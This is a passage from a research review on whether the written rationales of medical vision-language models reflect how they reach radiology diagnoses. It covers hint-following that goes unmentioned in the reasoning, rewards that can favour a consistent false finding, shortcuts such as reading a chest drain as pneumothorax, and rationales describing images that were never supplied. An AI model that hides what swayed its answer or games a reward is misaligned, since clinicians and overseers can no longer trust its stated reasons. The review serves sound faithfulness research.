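Some rival models generate text that rules out a disease, then label it as present. In one case, ESC-RL generates "without focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" and then labels pneumonia as present. In another, a model called MPO generates text that rules out both effusion and pneumothorax, then labels both as present. Such cases are uncommon. The two models' unsupported rates are only 0.6% and 1.3%, and these include omissions as well as denials, so the rate of outright contradictions must be lower.

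### HERO's support gate

Zhao and colleagues trained HERO with a form of GRPO that takes this kind of support into account. For each label, they compare the reference, the model's text and its answer, and give a score:

| Disease in the reference | In the model's text | In the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | +0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Yes | No | No | −1 |
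| No | No | No | +1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 |
| No | No | Yes | −1 |
| No | Yes | No | −1 |

The average over the labels, C, lies between −1 and 1. It enters the reward and also sets a gate

φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−5C))

which multiplies the output's effect on training. Musinguzi and colleagues used an all-or-nothing gate for each region, whereas this one varies smoothly and applies to the output as a whole. At C = 1 the gate is almost fully open, at 0.993. At C = 0 it is 0.5, and at C = −1 it is 0.007.

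One mistake barely changes the gate. If a model gets 13 labels right and adds an effusion that appears in neither the reference nor its own text, C falls to 12/14, or 0.86, but the gate falls only to 0.986. Zhao and colleagues chose this low sensitivity deliberately because their method for detecting mentions also makes mistakes. The gate also multiplies the penalty for a below-average output, so it weakens the push away from a badly supported output as well as the push towards it.

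The last three rows of the table matter most for transparency. When a patient has no effusion, a model loses 1 point for a false label if its text doesn't mention effusion, but only 0.5 if the text describes one. A model that gets the label wrong therefore scores higher if it also writes a false finding to support it. Once the text contains a false effusion, the model loses 0.5 points for repeating it in the answer and 1 point for correctly leaving it out. This part of the training favours repeating an error over correcting it, though HERO's other rewards include one for accurate answers.

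Removing the gate lowered RadGraph-F1 from 0.354 to 0.298 and F1 across the 14 labels from 0.574 to 0.561, but RadCliQ, where lower is better, improved from 1.178 to 1.036. Zhao and colleagues do not give the unsupported rate for the version without the gate, so it is unknown how much the gate contributes to HERO's rate of 0.001.

They recognise that self-consistency alone doesn't make reasoning faithful, and they propose a "rationale faithfulness" score. But this score uses the table above, so it measures whether the text and labels agree with each other and with the reference. A model could get a perfect score even if it took every label directly from the image.

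### Tracing a report's claims

ARIVE, which Huang and colleagues designed to process parts of the image again as it reasons, allows a closer test of a full report against the reasoning that precedes it. When ARIVE generates a box around an anatomical region, such as the heart, the system crops that part of the X-ray, encodes it with a second image encoder and inserts the result into the model's context. ARIVE then describes the region and either selects another or finishes the rationale. It writes the report with the whole image, the crops and its earlier text available.

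Huang and colleagues used a language model to extract individual claims from 100 reports and compare them with the rationales. The rationales fully supported 95.8% of the 597 claims and partially supported 3.9%, mostly because the report and rationale differed about change over time or degree of certainty. The other two claims, about an effusion and congested blood vessels, contradicted their rationales.

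They also checked whether the reports kept the findings in the rationales. Of 449 positive or uncertain findings, the reports kept 91.8% in full and 3.1% in part, and dropped 5.1%. The 23 dropped findings included eight about devices, five about pneumonia and four about edema. ARIVE therefore drops findings more often than it introduces new ones. Some of these omissions may be reasonable, for instance if the rationale raised pneumonia only as a remote possibility, but omitting a device or pneumonia could be a serious error.

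Looking back at the image appears to have helped. On 142 examples with abnormal findings, Huang and colleagues compared three versions, using F1 averaged over 14 types of observation. They scored the rationale and the report against reference labels, then against each other:

| Version | Rationale | Report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only rationale | 0.310 | 0.374 | 0.728 |
| Rationale with image regions | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.894 |
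| The same, plus reinforcement learning (ARIVE) | 0.451 | 0.444 | 0.887 |

With text-only rationales, the reports were more accurate than the reasoning before them. This hints at a direct route from the image. If the model took everything in the report from its rationale, the chain would be

patient → rationale → report

and the report could contain no more information about the patient than the rationale does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It limits information, though, and not accuracy. A model could read about edema and a large heart in its rationale and correctly guess an effusion because the three often occur together. The program that extracts labels may also read reports more reliably than rationales. The gap is therefore suggestive, and it disappears once the model inspects image regions.

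In the two versions with image regions, the rationale and report agree with each other about twice as well as either agrees with the reference, so most mistakes in one text must also appear in the other. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for correct observations in the report, agreement rose from 0.887 to 0.911 even though the report's accuracy score fell from 0.444 to 0.392.

Consistency also lets a reader trace ARIVE's false report of cardiomegaly back to an earlier step in its rationale. But the step where an error first appears may not have caused it. The rationale always comes before the report, so any error they share will appear in the rationale first.

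A radiologist rated 100 of ARIVE's rationales and gave them an average of 4.90 out of 5 for diagnostic traceability, which measures whether the report's main judgements can be found in the rationale. The rationales were less reliable at locating anatomy in the image, scoring 4.30, partly because some boxes cut off parts of the heart or left lung.

### Wrong answers with matching explanations

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) studied agreement on short questions about breast X-rays. One task was to assign a BI-RADS category from 0 to 6, and the other was to grade breast density from A to D. BI-RADS is radiologists' standard scale for mammograms, on which 0 means more imaging is needed and 1 means a normal result.

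The team tested four open models with four to eight billion parameters on more than 5,000 images per task, all from one collection. Two of the models, MedGemma and Lingshu, were trained on medical data. Each model had to choose an answer, give every option a confidence score from 0 to 100, and then explain its reasoning in one sentence.

The model gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Any agreement between them arose because the model wrote the explanation to match the answer, or because both came from the same reading of the question and image.

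On BI-RADS, the answer and explanation were both wrong in most of the cases where the explanation identified a category:

| Model | Answer and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 56% |
| Lingshu-7B | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92% |

Both parts were right in only 3% to 34% of cases. Nam and colleagues describe pairs as agreeing when both parts are wrong, but their definition doesn't require the parts to name the same wrong category, so some of these pairs may disagree. None of the four models did better at the task than always choosing the most common category, which would have been right 59.4% of the time. On breast density, both parts were wrong in 52% to 67% of cases.

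Checking that an answer and its explanation name the same category isn't enough, because the explanation may describe findings that belong to another. In one example, the correct category was 0. InternVL chose 0 and named it in its explanation, but the explanation also described a normal breast with no abnormalities, which would be category 1. MedGemma described the breast as normal and chose 1. Scoring only the answers would reward InternVL and penalise MedGemma, even though only MedGemma's answer followed from its description.

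Lingshu produced the opposite mismatch on a second collection, EMBED. In 54.6% of cases, its answer was wrong but its explanation pointed to the right category. The model may have identified the right category but failed to give it as its answer, or it may have often written "no abnormality" regardless of the image. The scoring program counted "no abnormality" as category 1, which was correct for 62.1% of the EMBED examinations, so a model that wrote this every time would score higher than Lingshu's explanations, which scored 57.6%.

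Extracting categories also adds noise. A simple matching program extracted them from the explanations, and its categories agreed with a human reader's on 80.8% of 120 examples and with a language model's on about 71% of a larger sample.

### Confidence and other signals

Nam and colleagues also tested whether confidence matched the evidence. They replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or removed it. Every question had a "None of the above" option, which was the correct answer in all three conditions.

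MedGemma never declined to choose a BI-RADS category, with or without a valid image, and its confidence stayed at about 95. Lingshu declined in 20.6% of the cases without a valid mammogram. InternVL declined in 13.7% of cases with the real image and 91.0% without it, which suggests that it detected the difference. Qwen declined in 91.7% of cases without a valid image, but it also declined in 62.8% with the real one, so much of the higher rate can't be attributed to the invalid image.

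Reordering the answer options and adding a few new ones changed 77% of MedGemma's BI-RADS answers and lowered its accuracy from 42.5% to 17.7%. Qwen changed 99% of its answers, often to one of the new options or to "None of the above". Rewording the question changed only 5% to 22% of BI-RADS answers. An answer based firmly on the mammogram should not change when the options are reordered.

These tests show that an answer and its explanation can be consistent with each other even when both depend on the question's format. The models were small, and general radiology training doesn't necessarily prepare a model for mammograms, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to report generators. Nam and colleagues say they can't distinguish an explanation that reflects the model's decision process from one written to justify the result.

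### What agreement tells an auditor

An auditor can find errors by looking for contradictions between a rationale and its report. If the rationale rules out an effusion and the report records one, at least one of them is wrong. A hospital could run this check automatically on every report and send the contradictions to a radiologist. The check does not require the correct diagnosis or any knowledge of how the model works.

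Agreement is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether the rationale and the report make mistakes independently. Suppose each is right about effusion in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time (81/82), compared with 90% for either text alone.

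Now suppose the report copies the rationale, which is right in 90% of cases. The two always agree, so their agreement leaves the auditor's confidence at 90%.

A rationale can't fully serve as both an explanation of the report and a check on its accuracy. It explains the report best when the report depends on it, as in Model A, but then their agreement is no evidence that either is correct. Model B processed the image separately for each text, so agreement could provide some reassurance about accuracy. This reassurance would be limited because both passes use the same image encoder and probably share many of its mistakes.

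HERO's low unsupported rate and ARIVE's high claim support could come from copying, from two readings of the same image, or from a mixture that varies between findings. Contradictions are more informative. DiagCoT's classification example shows at least that the answer did not follow the rationale's statement that the pleural spaces were clear.

### Rewarding agreement

If agreement is useful, training for it seems sensible. HERO's first version included a consistency reward, which compared the labels in the model's answer with the labels CheXbert extracted from its text. The model earned 2 points when both sets of labels marked a disease as present and 1 point when both marked it as absent, and it lost 0.3 points for a mismatch.

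This reward doesn't use the reference report. For a patient without an effusion, recording one in both places therefore earns 2 points for consistency, while leaving it out of both earns only 1. Two accuracy rewards counter this, each giving 1 point for a correct negative and subtracting 0.3 for a false positive. With equal weights, the truthful output earns 3 points in total and the consistent falsehood earns 1.4. The falsehood would earn more only if the consistency reward had more than 2.6 times the weight of each accuracy reward, so sensible weights can avoid the problem.

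The reward also doesn't require the answer to depend on the text. A model like B could raise its score by making its outputs less variable. Suppose that, for a given X-ray, it has a 0.9 probability of recording an effusion in its rationale and an independent 0.9 probability of recording one in its report. The two agree 82% of the time. If training raises both probabilities to 0.99, they agree 98% of the time, but neither has any more influence on the other. A model could also raise its score by writing shorter, vaguer rationales, which give the report little to contradict.

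Rewarding agreement does encourage dependence on the rationale when the outputs that GRPO compares for one image have different rationales. If half of them record an effusion and half don't, reports written straight from the image can't match them all, but reports that copy their own rationales can. This incentive lasts only as long as the rationales vary, and Zhao and colleagues found that rewards based on HERO's findings text alone differed very little between outputs sampled for the same X-ray.

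## Changing the image or the prompt to see what the rationale admits

Comparing a rationale with its report can't show why the two agree, because both come from a single run on a single input. Researchers can learn more by running the model on the original image and prompt, then adding or removing something that should affect the answer and running it again. They then check whether the answer changed and whether the rationale mentions what they added or removed.

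### A diagnosis planted in the prompt

Suppose a chest X-ray shows clear pleural spaces, and a model correctly answers that there is no effusion. A researcher then keeps the image the same but adds a sentence to the prompt: "A colleague thinks there is a left pleural effusion." *EchoBench* (2025), a test of medical vision-language models, uses suggestions like this, including a claim of "strong agreement that they matched a diagnosis of 'barrett's esophagus'" among colleagues who had discussed similar cases.

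There are four possible outcomes:

| | Rationale mentions the colleague | Rationale doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to "effusion" | "A colleague suspects fluid, and I agree" | "The left angle is blunted" |
| Answer stays "no effusion" | "A colleague suspects fluid, but the angle is sharp" | "The left angle is sharp" |

The top right outcome is the most worrying. Only the suggestion differed between the two runs, so, random variation aside, it changed the answer, yet the rationale gives the image as the reason. In the top left outcome, the answer is just as wrong, but the rationale mentions the colleague's suggestion, so a reader can discount the answer.

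The bottom left may reflect good judgement, but the model might have kept its answer even if it had written nothing about the colleague. In the bottom right, the suggestion didn't change the answer, so there was no influence to disclose.

Even in the top right, the rationale may still have driven the answer. The suggestion could have led the model to write that the angle was blunted, and that sentence could then have led it to answer "effusion":

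suggestion → rationale → answer

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning was only for show. But a clinician still wouldn't know why the model had changed its description of an angle from sharp to blunted.

### How often the hint goes unmentioned

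In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 100 text-only medical exam questions, adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. A keyword search counted the mentions and may have missed subtle ones.

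The same team also tried a weaker cue, giving the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but a low rate of mentions is a bad sign only when the cue changes answers, and this one rarely did.

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to chest X-rays. The researchers asked six vision-language models questions about X-rays, made controlled changes to the text and the image, including planted cues, and scored the written explanations on three scales. Clinical fidelity is about the medical content of an explanation, causal attribution is about whether it mentions what influenced the answer, and confidence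 calibration is about whether its tone of certainty is justified.

Four radiologists took part in a study to check the scores. Moll and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to measure agreement, which compares how two raters order pairs of explanations. It is 1 when the raters order every pair the same way and 0 when their orderings are unrelated. The last column below converts it to the percentage of pairs ordered the same way, assuming no ties. Chance agreement would be 50%.

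| Scale | Tau-b with radiologists | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | about 84% |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | about 69% |
| Confidence | 0.091 | about 55% |

The confidence score is therefore little better than chance at predicting a radiologist's ordering, and Moll and colleagues advise caution with it. Yet even 0.091 falls within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves, so some of them must have agreed with each other just as little. The problem may be judging certainty from tone, since one radiologist might read "findings consistent with effusion" as firm and another as hedged.

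Some open models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy, but their explanations scored lower. On attribution, the proprietary models scored 25.0%, which is still a low score, and the open ones scored 1.4%. On fidelity, the proprietary models were often but not always ahead, with 36.1% against 31.7%. The attribution gap is much larger, and the radiologists' ratings support the attribution scale best. Six models are too few to show whether size, training or something else explains this gap, but it is relevant to report generators because DiagCoT and most of its rivals are built on open models.

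### Naming a cue without using the image

Moll and colleagues also found that rationales that acknowledged a planted cue were not always grounded in the image. A rationale for an X-ray with a sharp left angle could read, "A colleague suspects an effusion, and the blunted left angle confirms it." A score that counts mentions of the cue would credit this rationale, even though the blunted angle it describes isn't there.

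Mentions can even become more common as a model gets easier to mislead. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed this with pictures of coloured shapes. They drew marks on the image that endorsed a wrong answer, then added a written hint that endorsed the same answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures that it had answered correctly without cues:

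| Outcome | Marks only | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, cue mentioned | 4 | 43 |
| Wrong answer, no cue mentioned | 40 | 6 |
| Endorsed answer avoided, cue mentioned | 3 | 0 |
| Endorsed answer avoided, no cue mentioned | 3 | 1 |

With the written hint, cases of unmentioned influence fell from 40 to 6, but endorsed wrong answers rose from 44 to 49. The apparent gain in transparency was also incomplete, because most explanations for those 49 answers left out the marks. Of the 49, 35 mentioned only the written hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. The pattern varied between models. On recoloured photographs, both wrong answers and unmentioned influence increased in all four models tested.

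This fits Moll and colleagues' finding that text cues shifted explanations more than visual cues did. The finding is discouraging for radiology, where many of the shortcuts developers worry about are in the image.

Asking for disclosure doesn't necessarily help either. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues first, the number of cases where a cue influenced the answer without being mentioned fell from 6 of 40 to none, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer in 39 of the 40. A report generator trained to mention every cue might likewise disclose them all and still make the same mistakes.

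### Taking the image away

A more drastic change is removing the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images or telling the models they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

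The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. It diagnosed disease more often than it gave a normal result, and the diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A plausible explanation, from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), is that people usually ask about an image because it shows something notable, so a model that invents a missing image from the question will tend to invent a notable one.

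Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with all images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to those of models with image access, and sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A model with no image encoder can therefore learn to write convincing visual reasoning, so Asadi and colleagues conclude that reasoning text alone isn't proof that a model used an image.

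A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show whether the model did so, and compares answers with and without the image as a proxy. Such comparisons suggest that models rely partly on the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues collected 175 questions from a medical journal's image challenge, all of which clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, which is the better response, so it scored only 3%.

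Gu and colleagues then found a likely source of the extra 18 points. When they replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20%. It had apparently been using associations between the question and the usual options. In a manual review, they also found correct answers whose rationales described features that were not in the image. A reader of such a rationale would think the model had recognised a lesion when it had eliminated unlikely options. Report generators don't choose from a list, so they can't take this shortcut, but they can still rely on what reports usually contain.

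### Another patient's X-ray

Models may behave unusually when the image is missing, so swapping in another real X-ray is a fairer test. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about findings in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. For each question a model had answered correctly, they substituted another patient's X-ray with either the same status for that finding or the opposite one. An ideal model would always change its answer when the status was opposite and never when it was the same. In a separate test, they blacked out the region a radiologist had marked in cases where the finding was present.

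| Model | Changed, same status | Changed, opposite status | Changed, region blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 18% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 34% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | 40% (25 cases) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% | 6% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding's status had changed. The other three vision-language models used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

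The classifier in the last row receives nothing except the image, yet blacking out the marked region changed only 6% of its correct answers. It must have used other parts of the X-ray, perhaps related findings nearby. A model that keeps its answer without the marked region may therefore still be using the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues collected short answers without rationales, but *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the explanation that can accompany an answer that does not change with the image. Given an X-ray with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT-7B denied it and described well-expanded lungs, no air outside them and a central mediastinum. These anatomical details sound like reasons, but neither HuatuoGPT-7B nor Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for any of the 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax.

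### Editing one finding out of the image

A black rectangle doesn't look like anything in a normal X-ray, and a model may react to the rectangle itself. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used an image-editing model called RadEdit to repaint the region instead. They started with 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked in three chest X-ray collections, and asked six open models whether there was evidence of each finding. Whenever a model answered correctly, they made two kinds of edit:

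- They removed the finding from the marked region, which should change the answer to no.
- They repainted everything outside the region, which should leave the answer at yes.

They counted an answer as grounded only if it passed both tests. They also ran the whole procedure twice, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning. Adding up their results over all models and collections gives these shares of all questions:

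| | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 49% | about 57% |
| Correct and grounded | 5.1% | 5.6% |

The grounded share ranged from 1.4% to 20% across individual models and collections. Writing out the reasoning made correct answers more common but barely increased the share that passed the grounding tests. Since every finding in the set was present, a model could raise its accuracy by answering yes more often.

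These figures understate how much the models used the image, because the filter also rejects answers based on several regions or on a global feature, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. And repainting everything outside a small box changes the image so much that it might alter even a well-founded answer. Still, with or without written reasoning, only about one correct answer in ten demonstrably depended on the region an expert would point to.

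For the answers that did pass, the region on which the model's answer depended is known, which is rare. Xiong and colleagues used these answers to test 11 methods for highlighting the evidence behind an answer, and none worked reliably. One approach was to ask the model for the coordinates of its evidence. On direct answers, the resulting boxes had an average IoU of only 2% to 8% with the verified region, depending on the collection. When the model named the region in words and a separate program outlined it, the IoU rose to between 8% and 38%. The models may be worse at writing coordinates than at naming the right area, though the outlines were often much too broad.

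The team's own method, MedFocus, blacks out one anatomical region c at a time and measures how much less probable the original output becomes:

Δ_c = Σₜ max(0, log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | x_c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the original image (the notation omits the question), x_c is the image without region c, and yₜ is the token at position t. MedFocus highlights the region with the largest total. Its highlighted regions had an average IoU of 54%, 15% and 33% on the three collections, better than any of the 11 existing methods. MedFocus can also show which words in a rationale depend on which region, so it directly tests the link from image to rationale.

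Xiong and colleagues found that written reasoning depended on at least one anatomical region more often than direct answers did, and they suggest that reasoning encourages models to use anatomical evidence. However, length alone could explain much of the difference. Their formula adds up every drop in probability and ignores every rise, so longer outputs tend to get a higher total, Δ_c. An output counts as depending on a region once Δ_c exceeds about 0.29. A single-token answer must lose a quarter of its probability to reach that threshold, but a 200-token rationale reaches it if its tokens lose an average of 0.14% each.

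### A drain in place of a pneumothorax

Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so the two often appear together in hospital image collections. A model can then learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. This is dangerous because the patients who most urgently need the diagnosis are those without a drain.

There is good evidence that image models take this shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study in which six models trained to match images with text did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds the shortcut into its training data, where 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses data in which every pneumothorax case has a drain, then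 searches for image features that mark the tube rather than the disease.

These studies look for the shortcut in a model's performance or internal features, and the classifiers they examine don't write rationales. No study seems to have tested whether a model that relies on a drain as a shortcut mentions this in its rationale.

Researchers could run such a test with the tools that Xiong and colleagues used. They could take X-rays that show both a pneumothorax and a drain, edit out only the drain, and see whether the diagnosis disappears. If it does, the diagnosis depended on the drain, and the original rationale should have given the drain as a reason. Mentioning the drain would not be enough, because DiagCoT's rationales routinely list tubes and lines. "There is a right chest drain" could appear in a rationale that bases the diagnosis of pneumothorax entirely on a visible lung edge.

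Chain-of-thought supervision probably makes a model less likely to disclose that it inferred a pneumothorax from a chest drain. A teacher model that has the human report will justify the diagnosis with textbook signs rather than write "there is a drain, so there is probably a pneumothorax". The student is therefore trained on few or no sentences of that kind, even if it relies on the drain to reach the diagnosis.

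### From short questions to full reports

Nearly all of these tests use short questions, many of them answerable with yes or no. A report contains many findings, and each could depend on the image to a different degree. The planted cues are also artificial, since radiologists aren't given hints such as "the correct answer is option B". The closest natural equivalent is the reason for the exam, such as "breathless, rule out effusion", which a radiologist is supposed to take into account. A model's response to a planted cue may not predict its response to this kind of clinical information.

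The few tests on full reports mostly involve generators without rationales. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that removing the image changed the generated reports. But some generators produce stock text even when given a real scan. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes a CT system that wrote the same report, word for word, for more than a quarter of its cases.

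Liu and colleagues also test individual findings. They make one version of the X-ray that shows only the diseased region and another with that region removed, then check which findings the generator reports. For the first version, the score is zero if the report gets the target finding wrong. Otherwise it is

1 − (other findings reported) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of findings that the labelling program checks. With 14 findings, a report that correctly records an effusion but adds edema and an enlarged heart scores 1 − 2/13, or 0.85. The deduction stops a generator from scoring well by reporting everything. A cut-out region on an empty background is far from a normal X-ray, however, so a poor score may partly reflect the strangeness of the image.

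The version with the region removed would be particularly useful for testing a generator that writes rationales. If the effusion disappears from the rationale but stays in the report, the report must have a source for it other than the rationale. If it disappears from both, the image influenced both texts, but the change in the image could have affected the report directly or through the rationale.

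## Editing the rationale to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can separate the two routes from image to report by editing the rationale while keeping the image and question fixed. Any change in the output must then come from the edited rationale.

### Tests on text-only models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model with 175 billion parameters reason through multiple-choice questions, then interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

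- They cut it short and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue reasoning from there.
- They replaced it with a row of dots.
- They had a language model paraphrase it.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share of the whole population owning at least four is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The edit clearly affected the answer, even though the model did not choose the value it had calculated.

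The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers to algebra problems but fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions. This dependence had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. Larger models' answers usually depended less on the reasoning.

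The dots tested whether a model benefits merely from the extra computation it performs while writing. They did not improve accuracy. Later work, including *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, uses a single set of three dots because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. Paraphrasing the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that its content mattered rather than its exact wording. Lanham and colleagues treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but none of the tests proves that the reasoning is faithful.

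### Changing one clinical detail

Bhowal and colleagues applied this approach to medical images in a procedure called CoT-Mediate. They tested two small open models, LLaVA-Med (seven billion parameters) and MedGemma (four billion), on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, whose images include chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans and head scans. Their main results cover about 520 questions per model, most of them yes-or-no questions.

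The procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes a short rationale and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the rationale, such as the size of a finding or the side it is on, and states the answer that the edited text implies.
3. The researchers return the edited text to the model with the same image and question, and record the new answer.

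They carried out the third step in two ways. The first puts the text in the prompt under the label "Evidence" and instructs the model to base its answer only on that text. The second, prefix-forcing, puts the text between "think" tags as if the model had just written it, and the model adds only the answer.

One of LLaVA-Med's rationales contains the words "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". Suppose the model was asked whether the heart is enlarged and answered yes. Changing "enlarged" to "normal in size" would make the rationale imply no. If the model then answers no, its answer has followed the text, and the item counts as faithful mediation. If it still answers yes, the item counts as decoupled.

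An item is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the model's baseline answer. The baseline is the answer the model gives when the researchers return its own unedited rationale in the same way. They needed this comparison because adding any text can change an answer. Showing the models their own unedited rationales as evidence changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, compared with showing the image alone. The two main scores are

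mediation score = answers that move to the implied value / eligible items

decoupling rate = answers that stay at the baseline / eligible items

With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med had 479 eligible items. Its answer changed to the one the edited rationale implied in 352 of them and stayed the same in 114, giving a mediation score of 73.5% and a decoupling rate of 23.8%. The other 13 answers fitted neither category, nearly all because the scoring program could not process questions with options other than yes and no, such as whether an abnormality is bright or dark.

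### How often the answer followed

| | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forced | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, prefix-forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation score | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Decoupling rate | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Answer changed after a paraphrase | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

With prefix-forcing, both models' answers followed the edited rationale in most eligible cases. This is direct evidence that a medical model's written reasoning can drive its answer. The comparisons of accuracy and consistency could not provide such evidence.

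The paraphrase control is essential because a model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would have a mediation score of about 50%. If its answer changed, it could only move to the implied value. Rewording a rationale without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edits.

The rationales were short, however, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, so the edited detail often amounts to the answer. A model that turns "the heart is normal in size" into "no" has copied a conclusion and may not have reasoned from a sign to a diagnosis.

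It is also unclear whether LLaVA-Med usually gave its answer or its justification first. The model replied in plain prose instead of using the requested "think" tags, and the researchers separated the answer from the justification without reporting their original order. Prefix-forcing may therefore have sometimes placed a justification before an answer that it had originally followed. The 73.5% shows that LLaVA-Med can use a justification placed before the answer, but not that it normally does so.

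### Evidence or the model's own words

LLaVA-Med's mediation score depended heavily on how the researchers returned the edited text to the model. On the 460 items eligible under both methods, the score was 39.8 points higher with prefix-forcing than when the edit was presented as evidence. For MedGemma, the difference was 4.9 points on 364 items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Bhowal and colleagues conclude that presenting the edit as evidence gives only a lower bound on how far a model uses its reasoning.

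The two prompts differ in their instructions as well as in the position of the text. The evidence prompt tells the model to rely only on the text, while the prefix-forced prompt keeps the original instruction to reason only from the image. LLaVA-Med followed the text more often with the prefix-forced prompt, so following instructions is unlikely to explain the higher score. But because the instructions differ, the gap doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

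The researchers then removed the instruction to rely on the text and varied only the label above the text. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in 34.3% of cases when the label was "Evidence", about 24% when the label named a senior radiologist or a medical student, and 16.0% when it was "Your own earlier finding". MedGemma's rate stayed between 42.5% and 46.9% and was lowest when the label named a medical student.

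This matters for any system that lets a radiologist correct a rationale. An interface could overwrite the faulty sentence and let the model continue, or it could send a message such as "you previously found a small effusion, but there is none". LLaVA-Med followed the same kind of text more than four times as often when the text was placed in the model's own reasoning as when it was only labeled as the model's own. A developer would have to test the actual interface, because results from prefix-forcing don't apply to corrections sent in a chat.

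### Edits to side, size and presence

The overall scores hide large differences between clinical details. These are the mediation scores with prefix-forcing, along with the number of eligible items:

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 86.0% (285) | 74.3% (171) |
| Size | 72.5% (40) | 63.5% (63) |
| Severity | 66.7% (9) | 50.0% (12) |
| Diagnosis | 65.4% (26) | 56.2% (16) |
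| Location | 54.5% (22) | 42.1% (38) |
| Density | 47.1% (17) | 38.5% (52) |
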